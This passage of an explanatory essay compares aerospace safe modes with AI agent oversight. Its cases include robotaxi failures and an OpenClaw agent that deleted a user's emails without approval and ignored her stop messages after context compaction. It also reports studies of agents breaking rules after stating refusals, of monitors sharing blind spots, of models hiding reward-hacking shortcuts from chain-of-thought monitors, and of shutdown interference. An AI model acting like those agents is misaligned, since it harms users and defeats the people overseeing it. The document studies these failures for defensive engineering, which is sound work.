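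Exponent found no evidence of broken hardware or software faults that could have contributed. The car's self-checks therefore had no failed part to report, and its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, an error similar to the false angle-of-attack data on Qantas 72. A comparison of wheel speeds, which did not depend on interpreting the accident correctly, finally stopped the car. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues that the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block.

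Pulling over is a sensible default when a car has a minor fault on a busy street. But it is safe only if the car can move without hurting anyone, and after a collision the software may be unable to tell whether it can. Staying put after a side impact blocks a lane, while pulling over after a frontal impact with a pedestrian can kill her. Unless the software can rule out a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the car should stay where it is, because that does less harm if the software has misclassified the collision.

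On a city street at low speed, the safest action is usually to stay still. On a motorway, a car stopped in a fast lane may cause another crash, so it can't be banned from moving in every case. After any impact with a person or unknown object, a car could hold its position until someone had looked at the camera images. Cruise's cars already sent a recording to remote staff within seconds of a collision, but the car in this crash started moving again almost at once and was stationary seven seconds later, before anyone could have studied the recording and intervened.

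An AI agent can make the same kind of mistake when it cleans up after an error. Suppose a batch of payments fails halfway and the agent's default is to reverse everything it has sent. If it has misjudged which payments went through, the clean-up creates new errors. Freezing the batch and listing the payments whose status is uncertain would be safer.

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and more than 100 employees knew before the company briefed officials that day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that staff had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

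Cruise's leaders had considered grounding the fleet until engineers found a fix, but decided against it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone, although it interviewed only the company's side. The car's monitoring had worked well enough to show what happened, but the regulators who could stop the fleet depended on Cruise to tell them.

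### Waymo, December 2025: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion.

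Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals went dark around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise far above their usual volume. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they couldn't proceed without outside help, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The total of 1,593 overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. It also counts stops rather than cars, although San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) later described it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

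The delays did the most damage when the cars obstructed emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance's arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent over two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. In the end, the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

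The city used the hotline to tell Waymo to move a car, so the hotline served the oversight function of command. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a hearing in March 2026 that the surge in assistance requests had also delayed its answers to the hotline. The cars' requests for help had therefore delayed people's orders to move them. There had already been problems with the hotline on one day in June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without an effective response and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

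Waymo's explanation may be incomplete. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which the cars may have needed to reach an agent. Waymo's accounts mention only the backlog. But a backlog is enough to explain stalled cars, and the surge at 5 p.m. is consistent with one.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is fair for the individual cars, since each was following a cautious rule from Waymo's early deployment, when far fewer cars could ask for remote help at once. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular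 cars first, which is hard if remote staff treat each car's request separately.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so that managers can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. At the March hearing, it described further training for hotline staff and a way to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

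These changes should help in the next power cut, but they may help much less in an emergency that raises different questions, such as an earthquake that leaves rubble in the road. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the companies could handle such an emergency. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with each fleet, along with joint exercises to test them.

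Extra remote staff may not help if many cars fail together. On 31 March 2026, over 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at about the same time in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes. Some couldn't open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) attributes the count of stopped cars to the city's traffic police but gives no established cause.

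### How many people it takes

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and an answer takes 30 seconds. The work comes to:

1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds per hour

One person can work 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the requests keep about eight people fully busy, and the company needs extra staff for busy moments. If the cars ask independently of each other, more than 17 will need an answer at the same moment only about 0.2% of the time, so 17 staff would look like a generous margin.

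A power cut makes the cars ask for help at the same time. If each car asks ten times an hour, the company needs about 83 people to respond. Its 17 people can answer only 2,040 of the 10,000 requests each hour.

The queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car can't send another request. If each car sends one request for every six minutes it spends moving, 204 moving cars will produce 2,040 requests an hour, the most the staff can handle. The fleet settles at that point, with the other 796 cars standing still for an average of about 23 minutes each. About half the fleet would be stationary six minutes after the surge began, so a manager who took an hour to notice would be far too late.

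The figure of 17 assumed independence, but a common cause broke that assumption, as with identical flight computers. Waymo's real numbers are different and mostly unknown. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each agent could answer a question every 30 seconds, together they could handle 2.8 questions per car per hour.

A company can hire more staff, but it would pay most of them to wait for a rare event. It can reduce the number of questions by answering one for a whole district, as Waymo's blackout marking partly does. It can also take cars off the road before the queue builds up. A car that has waited too long could pull over by itself, if it can do so safely, so that a slow answer delays the passenger but doesn't leave the car blocking an ambulance.

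The bookkeeper who supervises an invoice-paying agent can run out of time in the same way. Suppose the agent asks for approval whenever an invoice looks unusual, which happens five times a day. Then a large supplier changes its invoice format, and 400 requests arrive in one morning. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours. The agent may wait for approval while the bills go unpaid. Or the bookkeeper may start approving requests without reading them, and the log will contain 400 human approvals for requests that nobody checked.

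The harness could count the requests, start no new payments when requests pile up, and present the 400 requests as one question about one supplier. The stop button should bypass that queue. San Francisco's dispatchers spent most of their calls on hold because the line they used to get cars moved depended on the same overloaded operation that handled the cars' questions.

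## The OpenClaw inbox incident, 2026: an agent that did not obey a stop message

A stop order can fail even when one person is supervising one agent. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted on X that an agent had started deleting her emails without permission and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people install on their own computers and control through messaging apps.

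### What happened

The programmer Simon Willison reproduces Yue's two posts and describes her screenshot in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026). Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This request had worked on what she called her toy inbox. Goldman reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) that it had worked there for weeks.

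Her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary to free space in the context window. Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during the compaction.

The agent then began deleting old emails in bulk. In a comment in one of its commands, it proposed trashing everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She stopped the deletions by killing all the processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

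Yue's two posts don't give the number of emails deleted, and other accounts disagree. Goldman reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while Windows Central reports that it deleted "a huge chunk" of it. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. "Entire inbox" is probably too strong, because the command in the screenshot would not have deleted recent emails or those on the keep list.

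People can usually restore deleted emails from the trash folder, but an agent that also had permission to empty the trash could make the deletion permanent.

The agent's commands kept appearing on Yue's phone throughout the incident, so Yue could monitor the agent but could not command it or shut it down remotely. JPL ranks a spacecraft's uplink above its downlink to avoid this situation.

### Why the stop messages probably failed

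Users could stop an OpenClaw run from the chat. The harness compared each incoming message with a short list of stop words and aborted the run if one matched, without calling the model. The code change that expanded this list, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that it previously contained only "/stop" and the words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The whole message had to match, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, so "STOP OPENCLAW" would not have ended the run, although "Stop" would have.

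The table shows which of Yue's orders would abort a run under each version of the list. The last column is based on the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026).

| Yue's message | Old list | First version of the change | Version 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" | No | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes | Yes |

Yue didn't mention in her posts which version she was running, so we can only infer that her messages matched nothing on the list. The screenshot is consistent with this, and OpenClaw's developers soon added all three of her phrases to the list.

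The harness treated any message that didn't match as ordinary conversation and passed it to the model. The default around that time was apparently to collect such messages and deliver them together after the current run ended. If Yue's agent used that setting, the model would not have read her orders until it had finished deleting. The orders may never have reached the model, in which case the agent did not disobey her.

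The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now also includes "halt" and common stop words in other languages. It no longer includes "wait", perhaps because people often use that word in conversation. A panicked owner can still type something that isn't on the list, such as "no, leave those alone". A looser match would catch more of these messages, but it might also abort the run if someone wrote "stop showing me newsletters".

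Other messages now reach the model sooner. By default, OpenClaw delivers them after the model's current set of tool calls finishes and before calling the model again. A batch of deletions already under way would still go ahead, and the agent would stop afterwards only if the model complied with the message. Owners can instead choose the "interrupt" setting, which aborts the run when any new message arrives.

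Part of the stop path still depends on the agent. The documented way to end a background process that the agent has started is to ask the agent to kill it. This has the same weakness as Spirit's shutdown command, which depended on the part that had failed.

Killing the processes on the Mac mini did not depend on the model or the chat, but Yue had to be close enough to run to the computer. A user who was away from it, such as a bookkeeper on a train, would have needed another way to reach it.

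### A rule that existed only as text

The approval rule failed separately from the stop messages. It was a sentence in the model's context window, and apparently nothing in the software checked whether Yue had approved a deletion. Once the sentence was gone, the agent still had the task and access to the inbox.

Her test inbox could not have revealed this if it was too small to trigger compaction. Weeks of success showed that the agent followed the rule while the rule was in its context. TRW's simulation of Lewis had a similar gap, because it left out the thruster imbalance that made the satellite spin.

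OpenClaw can now put selected sections of a rules file back into the context after compaction. A code change, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable (#34556)*, lets owners choose the sections, such as one headed "Red Lines". This protects rules written in the file, but not a rule typed into the chat, as Yue's was.

### Recreating the inbox

Yue says that compaction removed the rule, but her posts don't include the summary the agent worked from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could have this effect in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails, totaling about 157,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The harness compacted the context when it passed 100,000 tokens.

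They told the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. The delete tool had no approval check, so only the instruction protected the emails. After compaction, they sent messages such as "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletion.

| Condition | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule repeated in the next message | 13 of 100 |

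The summary omitted the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%). These percentages are less precise than they look because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages.

Repeating the rule cut failures by more than half, to 13, which is still a lot for an agent that had just been reminded of it. In one of these sessions, the agent wrote its own statement resembling approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

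### Which rules disappear

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 different rules into long chats, agent sessions and research logs, and had several programs compact them. On average, only 17% of the rules survived. When the original was 100,000 tokens long, the compacted text was on average 182 times shorter.

Rules near the end of the text were more likely to survive summarisation. In one set of agent sessions, a summariser kept 36% of the rules from the beginning, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. An instruction given at the start of a long job, as Yue's was, is therefore the most likely to be lost. Calling a rule important made it more likely to be kept, but not enough to rely on.

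Most of these summarisers were fairly small models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on programming tasks long enough to need repeated compaction. The agent had to rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and don't base the new program on the old one. The harness's instructions explicitly required summaries to keep the user's constraints.

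Even so, the first summary left out an average of 0.9 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.9. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule left out of one is unlikely to return in the next. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about 0.5 rules per summary and never all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

Earlier compaction, which meant more summaries per run, made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but these rules existed only in the conversation. An owner who judged the agent by the quality of its work would therefore not notice that the rules were missing. But the experiment doesn't show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated began doing so before the first compaction.

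Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. An AI judge found that 81% of the instructions survived the next summary. This is probably a better guide than the 17% to what a coding agent loses in one compaction, because the users wrote these instructions as part of their own work. The summaries dropped only 6% of the instructions about which features to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone and 36% of those about how to work, which would include "Wait for my approval."

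### From a lost rule to a broken one

Losing a rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something the rules prohibited. While the rules were in context, no model broke them in any of its 27 trials. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of trials, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

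GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary that omitted the rule, and 0% of the time when he put the rule back. It also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed text of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the conversation does not explain the violations.

Whether an agent follows its rules can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that switched to a cheaper model for summaries could make its agent less safe without changing the model that makes the payments.

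Where the owner puts the rule also matters. In a test with three models, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction, but did not raise them when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the harness did not compact. Models were also much more likely to break a company's own rules than to do things they tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Deleting old newsletters is a normal task, so a model has little reason to refuse it once the approval rule is gone.

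Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, puts the rule back after every compaction. It takes about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main tests. That is a better result than the 13 failures in the inbox experiment, where the agent also received the rule again. The models were different, which may explain part of the gap. Chen's trials also ended after a single action, while the inbox agent kept working and had more chances to break the rule.

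Someone or something also has to identify the rules worth pinning. Wang and colleagues used a second, small model that read only the user's messages and kept a separate list of standing rules. It captured 90% to 95% of them, depending on the type of conversation, but averaged 88% for rules about what the agent may do. Missing about one rule in eight may be acceptable for formatting preferences, but not when the rule is the only thing preventing an agent from emptying an inbox.

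### When the agent refuses and then acts

An agent can also break a rule it has just stated. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four tasks of up to ten turns. One task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun".

Six models objected in words, but four of them then used their tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, repeatedly read the database file and then tried to run code to remove the record. Yu and colleagues call this safety drift. The refusal was only text, so it did not end the run, and the harness kept prompting the model for its next step.

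Some researchers use "operational hallucination" for an agent that keeps repeating an action without making progress. Llama-3.1, for example, correctly calculated a company's average profit and then recalculated it until it ran out of turns.

In this pilot study, each model ran the deletion task only once. The scoring counted any tool call as a failure, even if the agent only read the file, so the result does not mean that four models tried to delete the record. The study also did not test compaction. But it does suggest that keeping a rule in the context is not enough, as the inbox agent showed when it asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time.

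If the bookkeeper types "suggest payments, but wait for my approval" into the chat, the invoice-paying agent has the same two weaknesses as Yue's. A check outside the model would still block unapproved payments if a summary left out that instruction. The company could test its safeguards by running the agent in a copy of the payment system, with enough invoices to force several compactions. The bookkeeper would then try to stop the agent from a phone, in whatever words came to mind, and check that the payments had actually stopped.

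## What the cases share and where learned systems differ

Yue's inbox agent and the Spirit rover are very different machines, but in both cases an order to stop went through a part of the system that could not carry it out. The table compares ten failures in the same terms.

| Case | What failed | What was lost first | What survived | What restored control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, 1997 | A safe mode that could not hold the craft steady | Control of its attitude | A radio link, five minutes at a time | Nothing |
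| SOHO, 1998 | Command scripts, then a wrong diagnosis | The gyro that the emergency mode needed | A predictable orbit and a steady spin axis | Sunlight on the panels, then weeks of commands |
| Spirit, 2004 | File software that used up the memory | Most telemetry, and the ability to shut down | Radio tones and commands decoded in hardware | A hardware command to start without flash memory |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | An air-data unit that sent false readings | The autopilot, then pitch control for about two seconds | Manual flight | The false command ended and the stick worked again |
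| Air France 447, 2009 | Speed probes, probably blocked by ice | The autopilot and full stall protection | Manual flight, with valid pitch and thrust readings | Nothing |
| Cruise, 2023 | Software that misclassified a collision | A correct picture of what the car had hit | The brakes and a comparison of wheel speeds | The wheel-speed comparison stopped the car |
| Lunar Trailblazer, 2025 | A safe mode with a sign error | Solar power | A bare radio signal, for some hours | Nothing |
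| JetBlue A320, 2025 | Possibly one flight-control computer | Control of pitch, for several seconds | The autopilot | The autopilot, then a return to older software |
| Waymo, 2025 | Remote staff received too many questions | Prompt answers | Each car's own driving | Waymo suspended the service, and most cars drove on |
| OpenClaw inbox, 2026 | A summary that apparently omitted a rule | The approval rule, then the remote stop | The log on the owner's phone | The owner killed the processes at the computer |

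Several fallbacks depended on something that the fault, or an earlier mistake, had already removed. Wrong readings that looked valid led machines or their operators to make matters worse. A broken part often gave the same signal as a healthy part with nothing to report. People had usually had some warning but had not followed it up, partly because the fallback had worked in easier conditions. Where control returned, it was mostly through something simpler than the failed part.

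The table can't show how often these designs work, because a safe mode that works as intended rarely leads to a long investigation. The table also mixes failures that designers could have listed in advance with failures they could not have, and that distinction matters a great deal for AI agents.

### Wrong with every part healthy

Fault protection on a spacecraft starts with a list of what could break. Engineers can write a monitor for each fault because every part has a specification to check its behavior against.

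A language model can go wrong without any fault that a self-test would detect. Suppose a supplier sends two invoices on the same day, then writes "please ignore the earlier one", and the agent cancels the later one. This can happen even when the server has no memory errors, the model file matches its checksum and the harness cancels exactly the invoice that the model specified.

Aerospace has failures like this too. NASA and ESA found no anomalies on board SOHO. Engineers can add the command that SOHO's script left out, but when a model confuses two invoices, nobody can point to the line that caused the mistake. Its developers can train it on more examples and measure fewer mistakes, but they can't show that none remain.

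Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) explain in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that developers can't easily write a human rule into a model's learned patterns. Its training examples cover only a small sample of the conversations it could have, so training can make bad behaviour rarer but can't rule it out.

Much of the aerospace method still carries over. The harness, the credentials, the log and the bookkeeper's phone fail in ordinary ways that engineers can list. For the model itself, engineers can list the functions it might lose rather than the causes of each loss. JPL's command-loss timer works this way, responding when the spacecraft receives no commands, whatever the reason. A harness could respond to a payment that matches no order without knowing why the model proposed it. But this approach requires someone to define what the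 loss looks like, which is hard for many of an agent's actions.

### Limits that no instrument can measure

An accelerometer can measure an A330's load factor, but no instrument measures whether an action is harmful. If an AI agent writes to a late supplier, "we may have to look at other options", the sentence could be ordinary bargaining, a breach of an exclusive contract or an empty threat. Which of these it is depends on facts that are not in the email.

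Ramnauth and colleagues describe the same difficulty in care and education. A robot can follow a rule such as "don't touch the stove", but designers must turn "be empathetic" or "do not escalate conflict" into a test that software can apply during a conversation. The same reply can comfort one person and upset another. Harm may also build up over many replies that are each acceptable alone, as when a tutor's explanations gradually become too advanced.

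Ramnauth and colleagues' remedy, Grounded Observer, resembles runtime assurance. One model proposes a reply, and a second model checks it against rules that people wrote separately. The system can then block the reply, ask for another or steer the conversation elsewhere. They applied it to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They say it gives no absolute guarantee, because the observer has to estimate the state of the conversation and social norms are hard to turn into tests.

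Asking for another reply also gives the observer another chance to approve a bad one. Wan and colleagues identified this weakness in gates that test one proposal at a time.

Designers therefore face a trade-off between how much a guardrail covers and how firmly it can be enforced. They can set limits on measurable actions, such as how much an agent spends, how many files it deletes and whom it writes to, but a payment of the expected size to a fraudster could stay within those limits. The Simplex gate that failed to detect skipped checkpoints had the same problem, but its designers could at least have programmed in the checkpoints' locations.

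### An agent does not have to survive

The agent's problem is easier in one respect, because a spacecraft must have power for anyone to command it. Tim Furniss reported in FlightGlobal that SOHO could not pick up radio commands because its batteries were drained. Lewis and Lunar Trailblazer could not be rescued once they had lost power.

An agent's owner can shut it down completely and keep every oversight function, provided that the log, the console and the credentials are outside the agent. The owner can also tolerate false alarms, since a needless stop usually causes some delay but no loss of hardware.

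A company can also restart an AI agent repeatedly without using up spare parts, which is not true of a spacecraft. The SOHO Re-Certification Board's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998) noted that SOHO had lost its spare roll gyros by the time it was recovered, which made any future recovery riskier.

This advantage has limits. Some jobs are unsafe to interrupt, and stopping the agent does not recall an email it has sent or cancel a job it has scheduled on another computer. The advantage also shrinks as people come to depend on the agent. If an agent controls the heating in a care home in January, somebody has to keep the building warm after the agent stops, so its designers face the same problem as an airliner's designers. An agent that pays invoices can be paused for a day, so its designers should use the freedom to pause it and avoid giving it work that can't wait.

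### Two monitors with the same blind spot

Because a company can't list a model's faults or measure harm directly, it will probably use another model as a monitor. It may then add a second monitor in case the first misses something. How much the second adds depends on whether the two miss different things.

Take two monitors that each miss 1% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same action is:

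0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as a style of email that fools both. The common cause alone makes both monitors miss 0.1% of harmful actions. The other nine-tenths of the misses, 0.9% for each monitor, are still independent:

- Common cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%
- Independent misses that happen to coincide: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081, or about 0.008%
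- Total: about 0.11%

With these illustrative figures, the pair would miss about 1,080 out of a million harmful actions instead of 100, even though nine-tenths of each monitor's misses are independent of the other's. Adding a third monitor with the same blind spot would lower the miss rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Halving the shared portion of the misses, from a tenth to a twentieth, would lower it to 0.059%. The company would therefore gain far more from making its two monitors more different than from buying a third.

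Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for errors that two models share:

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the first and second monitors miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. With p₁ and p₂ at 1% and ρ at 0.1, the first term is 0.01% and the second is 0.099%, so the total is again about 0.11%.

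The formula also shows that correlation matters more as monitors get better. If two monitors each miss 30% of harmful actions, a correlation of 0.1 raises the share that both miss only from 9% to about 11%. If each misses 1%, the same correlation raises that share about elevenfold, from 0.01% to 0.11%.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Researchers have mostly used quizzes to measure how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

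Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after controlling for shared companies and architectures. A company that picks the two best models on the market as its monitors may therefore be picking two with similar blind spots.

The pattern appears in specialised subjects too. On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which model was right.

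Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on what a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

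9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Adding more similar models to the panel would never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

Human readers also disagree about some of these sentences, so a model is sometimes marked wrong only for siding with the minority. This explains little of the result. Kohli found that shared difficulty accounted for about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% when the items were sorted more finely.

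Averages over pairs can also hide the worst case, in which everything fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed the same 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs would predict. Chen interprets this as a sign of a common cause that pairwise figures can't reveal. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%. Flawed questions could also produce this pattern, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) doesn't rule them out as an explanation for the few confident errors it found in both OpenAI and Anthropic models.

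Buying monitors from different suppliers may do little to reduce the number of faults they both miss. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and the models' accuracy mattered at least as much as their family. A company would learn more by planting faults and counting how many both monitors miss than by checking that the monitors come from different suppliers.

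Checking whether models contradict themselves can find some shared errors even when the right answers are unknown. Gorbett and colleagues show each model a claim and its opposite separately. For the invoice agent, these could be "this invoice matches the order" and "this invoice does not match the order". If both monitors accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. The check misses any case where both monitors consistently give the wrong answer, because that looks exactly like agreement on the right one. Depending on the dataset, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

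If the correlations of 0.26 and 0.39 held for two monitors that each miss 1% of harmful actions, both would miss between 0.27% and 0.40% of those actions, which is 27 to 40 times the figure for independent monitors. This is not a forecast, because the models in these tests made mistakes far more than 1% of the time, most are no longer the best available, and judging a quiz question is different from checking a payment against an order. Attackers could make the real figure worse by repeatedly rewriting an email until it fools both monitors. The size of the error is uncertain, but an owner who multiplies the two miss rates together will underestimate how often both monitors miss the same harmful action.

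Two language models from rival companies have probably learned from much of the same text, which makes them more like two programs written from one specification than like Airbus's dissimilar computers. Simple code that adds up the day's payments won't repeat a language model's mistakes in interpreting an email, but it also can't evaluate the email.

### A signal that training can spoil

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor can read this text as well as the actions. Developers usually reward a model for its final answer and do not grade its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the reasoning may therefore reveal things that would be penalized in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

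OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning worked well for catching reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, as it wrote code, and was far more effective when it read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

If the monitor can recognise bad reasoning, developers could penalise such reasoning during training. OpenAI found that small amounts of this training produced more capable and better-aligned agents. But Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that, with enough pressure, models learn to write reasoning that hides their intent, which defeats the monitor.

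Google did this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also affecting the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning.
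- Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned. If the total rose by 26%, the model took 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. The number of hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

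This was one small run, and Google did not use it in any product. The 26% also refers to features that tend to accompany shortcuts, not to the shortcuts themselves. But in a similar run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. That supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, and Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

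Aerospace sensors don't have this problem. Ice can block a speed probe, but a probe doesn't learn to read low because engineers disliked its high readings. The change could happen without anyone at Google intending it, so a company that buys a model can't be sure how reliable its written reasoning is as evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. The bank's record of payments is a better basis for monitoring because it stays the same whatever the model writes, but it comes later, and the reasoning could have given a warning before the money left.

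### Faults that depend on who is looking

Researchers have also found that some models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test, and that some have interfered with attempts to shut them down. This matters for the engineering, whether or not such a model has anything like a motive, because aerospace engineers mostly assume that faults are not responses to the safeguards around them.

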